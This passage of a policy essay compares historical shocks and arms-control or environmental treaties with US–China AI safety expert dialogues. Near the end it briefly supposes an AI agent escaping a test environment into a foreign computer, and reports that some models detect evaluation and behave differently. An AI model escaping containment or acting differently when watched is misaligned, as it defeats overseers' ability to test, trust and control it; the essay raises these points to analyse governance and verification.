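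Countries also disagreed about when a government has to give warning, and this was only partly resolved. The duty applies only if a release could be significant for the safety of people in another country. The government responsible for the accident judges this first, so one that wanted to hide an accident could still claim that it was too small to matter abroad. Italy, Austria and Switzerland wanted the duty to apply as soon as a government took emergency measures to protect its own people. Switzerland's expert pointed out that European governments had interpreted the same radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl.

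Luxembourg objected that under the assistance convention, a country that had caused an accident could charge its victims for helping them. Luxembourg's expert said the country was very unlikely to sign it, and by August 1987 Luxembourg had signed only the notification convention.

Fifty countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the conventions as soon as the agency adopted them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The notification convention needed the consent of only three countries and took effect on 27 October 1986. The assistance convention took effect in February 1987.

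### How much did the preparation matter?

The experts negotiated for less than four weeks of the 153 days between the accident and the adoption of the treaties. Another two months passed between the board's decision and the experts' first meeting. The agency's staff could perhaps have written a simple draft in those two months without any guidelines, so the earlier work may have saved only weeks.

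The guidelines also could not settle the hardest question, because they did not discuss weapons accidents. More preparation may have helped the assistance convention, which Australia's expert called "a settled product" while delegations were still recording their disagreements over the scope of the notification convention. But the notification convention also dealt with a more sensitive subject, which may explain some of the difference.

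The guidelines had existed since January 1985, but in the following fifteen months no government managed to turn them into a treaty. The agency and most of the countries involved were the same before and after Chernobyl, but the politics changed. Austria's expert said it had taken considerable political will to turn the guidelines into draft conventions. Governments with nuclear industries needed to reassure the public, and Italy's expert said it would be unwise to keep building reactors without public support. The Soviet Union needed to repair its damaged reputation.

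The IAEA probably mattered more than the text. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to decide who would host the talks or whom to invite. The Option Space argues that without the IAEA, governments would probably have needed years to create a new forum. Its examples include the law of the sea negotiations, which took nine years but covered a far more complicated subject. It also cites the treaty banning landmines, which took 14 months and may be a better comparison, although that treaty also required much more of its members than the nuclear accident conventions did.

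The evidence for a trusted expert network is weaker. Eighteen of the 19 countries in the 1984 group sent experts to Vienna in 1986. Many governments therefore had some experience of working on the subject together, but they did not necessarily send the same people. The delegates had good access to their governments because they were acting on instructions. The Option Space also credits the agency's network of safety experts, including an advisory group that helped analyse Chernobyl, but that group was only set up in 1985. Soviet scientists may have built trust by being open about the accident, but they did not give foreign colleagues a full account until 25 August, ten days after the drafting had finished, so their openness cannot explain the text.

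The conventions required so little that the delegates hardly needed to trust one another. A country that receives a request for help must promptly say whether it can provide any, but it may refuse. Brazil's expert was pleased that neither convention had financial implications. There was no system of inspection, although Sweden had just shown that other countries would detect a large release. Neither convention limits weapons or requires anyone to close a reactor, so no country risked falling behind a rival by joining. The speed of the agreement is therefore weak evidence of how fast governments could agree to restrain a technology in which they are competing.

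### The ozone agreements

The agreements to protect the ozone layer required more of governments. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. After years of talks under the UN Environment Programme, governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical, because they could not agree on rival proposals for controlling CFCs.

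Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. News of this "ozone hole" made the danger vivid, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They agreed to review the limits regularly, which let them begin with a moderate cut and tighten it later. According to The Option Space, countries have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances relative to 1990 levels.

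The ozone case fits the claim about preparation better than Chernobyl does. When the ozone hole became known, governments already had a framework treaty, proposals for controls, and a group of atmospheric scientists who had worked on the problem for a decade. Haas's special issue later traced those scientists' influence.

The role of the shock is less clear. Scientists announced strong evidence that CFCs were causing the ozone hole only at the end of September 1987, two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Ben Norman's essay for The Option Space lists clear attribution as one of five conditions for agreement, and this condition was only partly met. Negotiators had to rely mainly on the broader theory that CFCs destroy ozone.

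Substitute chemicals were also less ready than the essay suggests. It says the chemical company DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives, but DuPont, though it knew of possible substitutes, had stopped most of its research on them around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, when new limits looked likely. The prospect of an agreement therefore helped produce one of the conditions that made agreement easier. DuPont's change of position still removed a powerful opponent, and Secretary of State George Shultz supported strong controls despite the Reagan administration's general dislike of regulation.

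### Fukushima and COVID-19

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Officials gave the accident the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA, the accident conventions and a 1994 convention on the safety of nuclear plants were already in place. Governments responded with a non-binding action plan. An IAEA article on the agency's treaties says that the legal part of the plan mainly emphasised carrying out existing treaties.

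One reason for the weaker response is that existing treaties had already filled the most obvious gaps. Much of the radioactive material also drifted over the Pacific, so fewer countries suffered direct harm. But Switzerland thought a gap remained, and in 2013 it proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 convention that would have set stricter safety aims for new reactors and applied them to older ones where possible. In 2015 the parties rejected the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims. A text in treaty language, an experienced institution and a recent disaster were not enough to secure a binding amendment that could have required expensive upgrades to old reactors.

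COVID-19 caused far more harm than either reactor accident, and public health already had an established international institution, the World Health Organization (WHO). After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments had revised the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. But no draft of a broader pandemic treaty existed when COVID-19 appeared. In December 2021, WHO members decided to negotiate one, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without the United States.

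The negotiations were difficult because the agreement had to divide scarce, valuable goods. Richer countries had bought up much of the early vaccine supply, and poorer ones wanted a share of future vaccines in return for quickly handing over samples of new viruses. In 2025 governments left the details of this exchange to an annex they had yet to negotiate. The United States and China also disputed where the virus had come from, which made technical cooperation harder.

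In a parallel negotiation, WHO members finished amending the existing health regulations in June 2024, almost a year before they adopted the new agreement. Having a text to amend probably helped, though the amendments also avoided much of the dispute over sharing vaccines.

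## What the historical cases show about necessity and sufficiency

Three more cases help test whether agreement after a shock requires a ready proposal: the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew thousands of weapons without signing anything.

The table compares them with the earlier cases. Readiness is scored from 1 (an idea) to 4 (a text with tested verification). The score reflects the situation just before the shock or, if there was no shock, before the main talks. The years are counted from the proposal in the last column.

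| Case | Shock | Readiness | Experts across the divide | Politics | Outcome | Years to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1945–46 | Hiroshima | 1 (2 by March 1946) | Little trust, some access | Stalin wanted his own bomb | None | – |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Soviet atomic test | None for this weapon | No contact | Hostile | Both built it | – |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953–57 | Soviet thermonuclear test | None | Almost none until 1955 | Joining cost Moscow little | Agency, no arms limits | 3 (speech, 1953) |
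| Open Skies, 1955 | None | 1 | No network | Soviet secrecy | Refused | – |
| Test detection, 1958 | None, but growing alarm over fallout | 1 to 2 | Good access, trust built at the talks | Washington divided | Moratorium, no treaty | Under 1 (offer, 1958) |
| Surprise attack, 1958 | First satellite | 1 | Access, little trust | No shared aim | None | – |
| Hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | 1 | Little role | Both leaders alarmed | Memorandum | Under 1 (US paper, 1962) |
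| Partial test ban, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | 3 | Some trust, better access in Moscow | Both leaders wanted a deal | Treaty | 1 (draft, 1962) |
| Missile defence, 1972 | None | 1 | Limited trust, growing access | Soviet forces had caught up | Treaty | 8 (US suggestion, 1964) |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | None involving biology | 3 | Access in Washington only | Nixon gave up the weapons | Treaty without inspectors | 3 (draft, 1969) |
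| Nuclear assistance, 1979 | Three Mile Island | 3 | Official contacts | Little pressure | Voluntary guidelines | – |
| Nuclear accidents, 1986 | Chernobyl | 2 to 3 | Good access, little need for trust | Moscow had a reputation to repair | Two conventions | 2 (guidelines, 1984–85) |
| Ozone, 1987 | Ozone hole | 2 | A decade of shared research | Industry dropped its opposition | Binding cuts | 2 (rival plans, 1985) |
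| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | None | 1 | Each side drafted alone | New Soviet leader | Treaty with inspectors | 6 (offer, 1981) |
| Presidential initiatives, 1991 | Coup attempt in Moscow | 1 | Small official teams | Worry about control of Soviet weapons | Parallel pledges | Under 1 (speech, 1991) |
| Open Skies, 1992 | None | 2 | Ministers mattered more | Gorbachev, then the failed coup | Treaty | 37 (offer, 1955) |
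| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Halabja | 3 (near 4 by 1989) | Long contact, good access | US conditions until 1991 | Treaty with inspectors | 9 (draft, 1984) |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | None | Near 4, monitoring only | Two decades of official joint work | Cold War over | Treaty not in force | 38 (design, 1958) |
| Reactor safety, 2011–15 | Fukushima | None for new rules | Existing official network | Upgrades expensive | Non-binding declaration | – |
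| Pandemics, 2025 | COVID-19 | None | Existing official network | Dispute over vaccines | Agreement, annex unfinished | 3 (decision, 2021) |

Thirteen of these cases began with a shock. Four of the five shocks before which governments had at least a design eventually led to an agreement, compared with four of the eight before which nobody had one. The difference is small, though in the direction the explanation predicts. If readiness had no effect and the eight agreements had fallen among the thirteen shocks at random, at least four of the five prepared cases would lead to an agreement about 32 per cent of the time.

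Three of the five prepared cases led to an agreement within three years of the shock, compared with two of the eight others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of preparation about 25 per cent of the time. The cases are also not independent, because two of them come from the Cuban crisis.

Shocks are not necessary for agreement either. Governments completed five treaties without one: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

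### Ready proposals that failed

Three Mile Island is the clearest evidence that a ready proposal is not sufficient for agreement. Governments already had model agreements on emergency assistance, but they did not adopt a general treaty until after Chernobyl.

The chemical attack on Halabja is the best test of a ready proposal and an expert network together. Both existed before the attack, but governments took almost five years after it to sign the chemical weapons treaty. The two conditions are therefore not sufficient for a prompt agreement.

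A ready proposal can also succeed only in part. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe how Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a few other Soviet officers secretly drafted a programme for eliminating all nuclear weapons. It was mostly ready by mid-1985, but they held it back until they thought leaders in both countries might be receptive. They took it to Gorbachev after he met Reagan in Geneva that November, and he announced it in January 1986. The officers behaved much like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. Reagan and his secretary of state took the programme seriously, but much of the US government and its allies resisted. Moscow managed to save only the part on intermediate-range missiles.

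### The hotline and the 1991 initiatives

During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. People had suggested a direct link well before then, with one unsuccessful proposal as early as 1958 (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The Soviet Union had included better communication between heads of government in an earlier disarmament programme, but would not separate it from the rest of the programme (Atomic Archive, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*). In the United States, Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin both promoted a hotline (27east, *High-Stakes Hotline*). A presidential task force recommended one, but neither the military nor the State Department approved (Gale, *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*).

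After the crisis, those objections no longer prevailed. The United States proposed the link in a working paper on 12 December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June. A teletype line opened on 30 August.

The hotline counts against the claim that governments need a design beforehand, unless the task force had worked out more than a recommendation. But the hotline was easy to design, because the two governments could test a teletype line by sending a message, and neither had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. Nor did they promise to use the line for reassurance. Miller notes that the Soviet premier used it to threaten military action during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967.

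The presidential nuclear initiatives are a harder case for defenders of the claim, because they removed so many weapons. In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, raising doubts about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Just over five weeks after the coup collapsed, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its ships. He asked Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals so far.

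Parts of the idea were older. In 1990, NATO had offered to remove its nuclear artillery shells from Europe if the Soviet Union reciprocated, but nobody had prepared the whole package. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, write that small teams in each capital developed the position, and that the Americans excluded even the State Department until the last moment.

The parallel announcements seem to count as an agreement, since each government asked the other to limit its weapons and both said they would. Rather than deny this, a defender of the claim would do better to reply that the initiatives were quick because they left out legal force and verification, which usually take time. NTI therefore says it is hard to know whether both countries complied. Pentagon civilians also insisted on keeping a significant share of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles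 in storage, and the United States did not decide to retire these until 2010.

There is even less evidence that an expert network must exist beforehand. Governments concluded the hotline, the accident conventions and the biological weapons treaty without relying on trusted experts on the other side. Networks may matter more for cooperation after a political opening. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis on American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, finds that contacts made before the Cold War ended were among the main reasons for the cooperation's early successes. The scientists' influence later weakened as Russian laboratories lost money and their members' interests diverged.

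### The zero option

On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union gave up its comparable missiles, including the new SS-20s. The Soviet missiles were already in place, while the first American ones would not arrive for two years.

Many of those involved expected a refusal, and some wanted one. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, Secretary of State Alexander Haig called the offer "not negotiable". Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed it, recalled that his superior Caspar Weinberger was doubtful at first because the Soviets might accept. Thomas Graham of the US arms control agency called it "a formula for stalemate". The president's directive gave the negotiators no fallback position. One participant, interviewed in ADST's *Paul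 Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), remembers that people saw the offer as an attempt to sabotage the talks.

Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that some officials denied having designed the offer to fail. *Milestones*, a State Department history, says Reagan wanted either meaningful reductions or no agreement at all. Reagan may therefore have been sincere about an offer that Perle did not expect to succeed. Richard Burt, a State Department official, told a peace activist that the administration had taken the idea for the slogan from protesters' banners.

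The INF talks failed at first. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), the United States offered in March 1983 to accept any equal number of warheads on each side, from zero to 572. The Soviet Union rejected any American deployment and walked out that November, as the first American missiles were arriving. Over the next year it started building more than ten new SS-20 bases. Talks resumed on 12 March 1985, the day after Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

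The United States submitted a draft treaty on 4 March 1987, the Soviet Union submitted its own on 27 April, and they signed a treaty on 8 December. The treaty went further than the 1981 offer and eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) describes its verification as new to arms control.

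The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credited American persistence and allied solidarity, but it was judging its own government's success. Persistence cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States had been willing to settle for equal deployments in 1983. The new Soviet leader was willing to accept much larger cuts than the United States made.

An offer can become a treaty even if some of its drafters wanted a refusal. Once Reagan had made his offer publicly, his government could not easily reject a Soviet acceptance. When Britain and the United States offered an atmospheric test ban in 1961, the drafters likewise did not expect Khrushchev to accept. Evidence that Baruch or Eisenhower wanted a propaganda victory does not prove that their proposals were useless. Sincerity probably matters more when the other side answers, because a government that only wanted a refusal may then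 look for a reason to withdraw the offer.

The Soviets may have had similar doubts about their own plan. The National Security Archive cites Gorbachev's spokesman as saying that the officers who drafted the 1986 abolition programme viewed it somewhat as the zero option's designers viewed their proposal.

### How hindsight distorts the cases

Most of the thirteen shocks are famous, and a shock is more likely to become famous if governments responded to it. Ben Norman, whose essay on "warning shots" covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, ozone depletion and COVID-19, suggests adding cases such as the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. No treaty limiting such attacks followed. A list with more forgotten shocks would contain more failures, but it isn't clear whether a proposal was ready in those cases.

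Proposals also become better known when they succeed. Eisenhower's Open Skies speech would probably get less attention if a treaty had not later used its name. Failed Soviet plans are especially hard to find because, as Savranskaya and Blanton point out, the General Staff's archives remain closed. Much of their account of the abolition programme comes from memoirs.

A large enough collection of old proposals will also contain a match for almost any agreement. Suppose 50 proposals are in circulation, and each has a 4 per cent chance of resembling what governments later decide to do. The chance that at least one fits is 87 per cent, even if none has any influence. Several earlier proposals resembled the hotline, so finding one of them is little proof that it had influence. The evidence is better when negotiators worked from a particular text, as they did in Moscow in 1963.

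Changes of leader make it harder to isolate the effect of a shock. Stalin died five months before the Soviet thermonuclear test of 1953, and Gorbachev took power thirteen months before Chernobyl, so the shocks may get credit for something the new leaders would have done anyway. Gorbachev's policies also affected the agreements on nuclear accidents, missiles, chemical weapons and Open Skies, so these cases are not fully independent. Anyone who grades a proposal's readiness today knows whether it succeeded, and may be tempted to grade the successes higher.

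### Parity, cost, verification and politics

**Parity** is the idea that rivals agree once neither is far ahead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Baruch Plan failed because Moscow thought it would preserve American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Parity also fits the missile defence treaty of 1972. It fits the 1963 treaty less well, since the United States still had far more nuclear weapons, and it does not explain why Moscow accepted unequal cuts in the 1987 treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

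Cost explains more of the cases. Governments moved quickly on the hotline and the accident conventions, which were cheap, and refused binding safety rules after Fukushima, which could have been expensive. Gorbachev thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. But the economic burden was already heavy under his predecessors, who kept adding missiles.

Verification technology clearly shaped the partial test ban and the missile defence treaty. In other cases the obstacle was permission to inspect: it was technically possible for foreigners to inspect a missile base long before 1987, but the Soviet government would not let them in. By 1987, according to the National Security Archive, many of the proposals for even more intrusive inspection came from the Soviet side.

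Domestic politics explains the timing best. Soviet military studies in 1968 and 1972 had already concluded that nuclear war in Europe would wreck the army's plans. The plans assumed an advance of 150 kilometres a day, but on a nuclear battlefield even 50 would be impossible, and most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. This analysis could not become stated policy while Communist Party doctrine required victory. The expert knowledge existed for more than a decade before Gorbachev gave the officers a leader who would act on it.

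Wittner goes further, arguing that modern arms control resulted primarily from a worldwide citizens' campaign. Protest helps explain why Reagan proposed the zero option, which he announced at an hour chosen for European audiences. It explains less well why the Soviets accepted it, because the protests of the early 1980s neither stopped the American missile deployment nor persuaded Moscow to remove its own missiles.

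"Favourable politics" can be defined to fit the outcome as easily as "ready" can. If historians call politics favourable whenever governments agree, no case can count against the explanation. To test it, they would need to judge leaders' willingness from earlier evidence, such as instructions to negotiators, before looking at the outcome.

### Norman's five conditions

Norman concludes that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions are already in place:

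1. an institution with the expertise and standing to bring governments together;
2. clear evidence of what caused the event;
3. harm that crosses borders;
4. political interests that favour cooperation;
5. solutions that governments can use quickly.

Chernobyl met all five of Norman's conditions. Halabja met most of them, but American and Soviet policy still prevented a treaty in 1988, which supports his emphasis on politics. Norman also includes an existing institution, which a theory about proposals and experts can leave out. Existing institutions helped with both the accident conventions and the chemical weapons treaty.

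The conditions are less useful for agreements on weapons. No institution managed the 1991 nuclear initiatives, and the coup attempt that year had done no physical harm abroad. The hotline followed a crisis in which war was feared but did not happen. Norman's list requires an institution to exist beforehand, but Atoms for Peace created one. His four cases concern accidents, pollution and disease, where governments more often face a common problem than a rival's advantage. Norman presents the list as a rough guide and does not claim that it predicts agreements.

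### The claim that survives

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that preparation mainly affects how quickly governments can finish an agreement once they want one, and how much that agreement can require. After the politics changed, negotiators quickly finished the partial test ban and the chemical weapons treaty from texts they already had. The agreements that governments reached without a prepared design all either avoided strict verification or, like the pandemic agreement, postponed a central dispute.

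Some cases count against even this. The 1991 initiatives were faster than any prepared treaty. The guidelines may have saved little time after Chernobyl, and Eisenhower's speech shaped little of the Open Skies Treaty.

The missile treaties are the most serious exceptions. In 1969 the negotiators on missile defence started with a theory and no draft, but produced strict limits that satellites could check. In 1987 the two governments signed a treaty with intrusive inspections nine months after that year's first exchange of drafts. They had already held talks for years, and the Soviet military had accepted inspection of exercises in 1986, but nobody had tried such inspections on missile bases.

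## AI safety expert networks compared with Cold War scientist channels

American and Chinese experts on AI have met regularly since 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. American and Soviet physicists had nothing comparable in 1946 or 1949. But the most useful Cold War contacts included individuals who understood the weapons, knew their counterparts and could also reach a decision-maker. In AI, different groups tend to have the technical knowledge, the relationships and the access.

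| Network | Who takes part | How often | Output | Known effect on a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Leading AI scientists and governance experts | 5 meetings since October 2023 | Signed statements | None documented |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Security scholars, former officials, retired officers | 14 meetings since October 2019 | Glossaries and papers | Supporters say it helped bring about official talks in 2024 |
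| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts from more than 30 countries | Editions in 2025 and 2026 | A survey of the evidence | A common reference, but its use is hard to trace |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government bodies, without China at its founding | Since November 2024 | Joint tests of models | Its members already work for governments |
| Concordia AI | A Beijing research group | Newsletter and annual report | Reporting on Chinese safety work | None documented |

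### The scientists' statements

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Bengio works in Canada, Russell in the United States, and Yao and Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). It has met about every seven and a half months, close to the pace of the early Pugwash conferences.

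In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the Venice meeting with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the first Pugwash conference. Like Pugwash, IDAIS relies on famous scientists, many of whom return. For example, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed both the Beijing and Venice statements, according to FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

In Shanghai in 2025, the scientists asked governments and researchers to keep advanced AI under human control, as Gu (2025) reported for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. In London in April 2026, they shifted their focus to criminals and terrorists. They predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to the statement reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability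 thresholds, test models before release, and delay those that crossed a threshold. They thought these rules should rest on "a legal compact" as well as voluntary promises.

The proposed compact is still an idea, the first degree of readiness, because the signatories did not say where the thresholds should lie or who would enforce it. Their proposal to screen orders for synthetic DNA is further along, since some countries already have rules to build on. The choice of subject probably made agreement easier, because neither government wants terrorists to have these capabilities, whereas each would have to give something up to limit its own military use of AI.

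Some Chinese members have a route to their government. Yao helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) describes as China's AI safety institute. Another Chinese expert, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai reports that he later warned of losing control of self-improving AI. His briefing shows that a scientist with such concerns can reach the top of the Communist Party, but not that IDAIS helped him.

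### Brookings–Tsinghua and the Geneva meeting

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded it, and the teams meet in neutral countries (Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*). Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 meetings by June 2026 in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*.

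The participants in the China-U.S. Track II dialogue on AI know more about security policy than about building AI. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University. Only one of the 17 is listed as running an engineering laboratory, and none as working for an AI company. A few "important team members" preferred to remain anonymous. The American participants include Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under President Biden.

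The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The chairs were Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The Track II dialogue helped lay the groundwork for these talks, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026). DefenseScoop (2024) quoted the stronger claim that without the dialogue, AI probably would not have been among the seven results the two presidents announced at their 2023 summit.

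Both claims may be true, but there is little public evidence for them. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Geneva meeting focused on military uses of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said officials discussed the technology's risks and global governance, so the officials may have spent little time on the subjects the Track II teams knew best.

Ryan Hass, who takes part in the dialogue, called the official talks "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the two governments had done too little diplomatic preparation and arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The private meetings, which had been held for nearly five years, had not prevented these problems.

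The closest match between the dialogue and a government commitment is on nuclear weapons. Before the Geneva meeting, the two teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping made a similar commitment in November 2024. The United States had already adopted this as policy in 2022, so the idea did not originate in the dialogue, but each government may have learned from the dialogue that the other would accept it.

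There were no more official talks for two years. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the presidents agreed to restart them in May 2026. The private dialogue continued in the meantime, one advantage of a channel that doesn't need either government's approval for every meeting.

### A common report and a network without China

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the second edition the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. Policy recommendations are outside its remit (AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*), so experts can agree on evidence without agreeing on what governments should do.

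The report covers Chinese policy as well as Western research. China Daily, a state newspaper, noted that the report highlights China's AI Safety Governance Framework and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. A common survey of this kind could help create the shared standards of evidence that Haas considered part of an epistemic community. The seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts gave negotiators more than this, because they also designed and tested a monitoring system.

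Governments have their own network of AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and six other members founded the network in November 2024. China was not a founding member, and CnAISDA was not set up until June 2025. After Chernobyl, by contrast, the Soviet Union and the United States could negotiate inside an agency they both already belonged to.

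Singapore provided another meeting place when it organised a scientific exchange in May 2026. Contributors to the resulting *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include people from Fudan University, Zhejiang University, Huawei and Japan's AI safety institute. A third country can sometimes bring together people who would struggle to meet in the United States, which has restricted trade with Huawei since 2019.

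Concordia AI describes Chinese safety work for foreign readers. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a column in The Korea Times, cites its finding that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the previous year. These figures help correct the impression that Chinese researchers ignore safety, but they also suggest that researchers' interest has not yet become normal practice in companies.

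### Knowledge inside companies

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites this difference as one reason AI arms control will be difficult. The difference also affects who belongs in an expert network. In 1958 Ernest Lawrence and Igor Tamm could draw on experience in their own countries' weapons programmes to discuss nuclear tests. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Zhipu employ the people with similar knowledge of AI.

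University scientists and governments may learn about a dangerous capability only when a company announces it. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would have to require their own companies to report serious incidents before they could warn each other. Even an expert with a foreign colleague's trust and a minister's attention could be unaware of what had happened.

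Company leaders also may not share the scientists' view of the danger. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, sees the two countries starting to agree that safety is important, citing public comments by the heads of Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, is less sure, and reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Zheng had described self-improving AI as a way to lose control. If the scientists and the developers disagree about this, they are not one epistemic community in Haas's sense, even within China.

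AI research is nevertheless much more open than weapons physics was. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test the models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a test of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. The testers did not need an inspection agreement, whereas American scientists had to wait until 1986 to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site.

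The Soviet Union was the more secretive side during the Cold War, but outsiders can now examine many leading Chinese models more closely than the best American ones, whose weights are secret. Even from published weights, outsiders can learn little about a company's unreleased models or about accidents during training.

### Shared terms without shared measurements

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams found early on that they used the same words differently. The Chinese side proposed 64 terms for a glossary and the American side 42, and Tsinghua CISS reported that the teams had reached a joint interpretation of 25. A joint interpretation did not always mean a common definition. For the first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", the teams compared the definitions their governments had already published. They released the glossary in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua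 participant, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped them see where their views of the risks differed.

At the end of September 2026 a Chinese expert called for a similar effort on newer risks. Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Tsinghua had also listed him as a member of its Track II team in 2024. Choi, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, relays the South China Morning Post's account of his proposal. Liu wanted governments, companies and researchers to agree on three things:

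- how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous;
- which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident;
- when rising risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training.

Liu said that neither country would have to share its models' weights or adopt the other's industrial policy. Scientists at the 2025 IDAIS meeting had called for "red lines", but Liu preferred rules that adjust as risks change, because the technology is moving too fast to draw fixed lines clearly. Since many of the best American models are closed, he also wanted American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, which made his proposal partly a request for more information from the other side.

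Common terms would help governments avoid misunderstandings about which incidents to report. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and enters a foreign computer without damaging it. One government might report this as an incident, while another might report only cases that cause damage. The second government's silence could then look like concealment.

But experts who agree on terms can still disagree about facts. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors used radiation detectors to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. AI experts have no equally accepted way to establish what a model might do. A model that fails a dangerous task in testing may still manage it with better instructions.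 Fattahi (2026) reports in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that some models have also learned to detect when they are being evaluated, so their behaviour in a test may be misleading.

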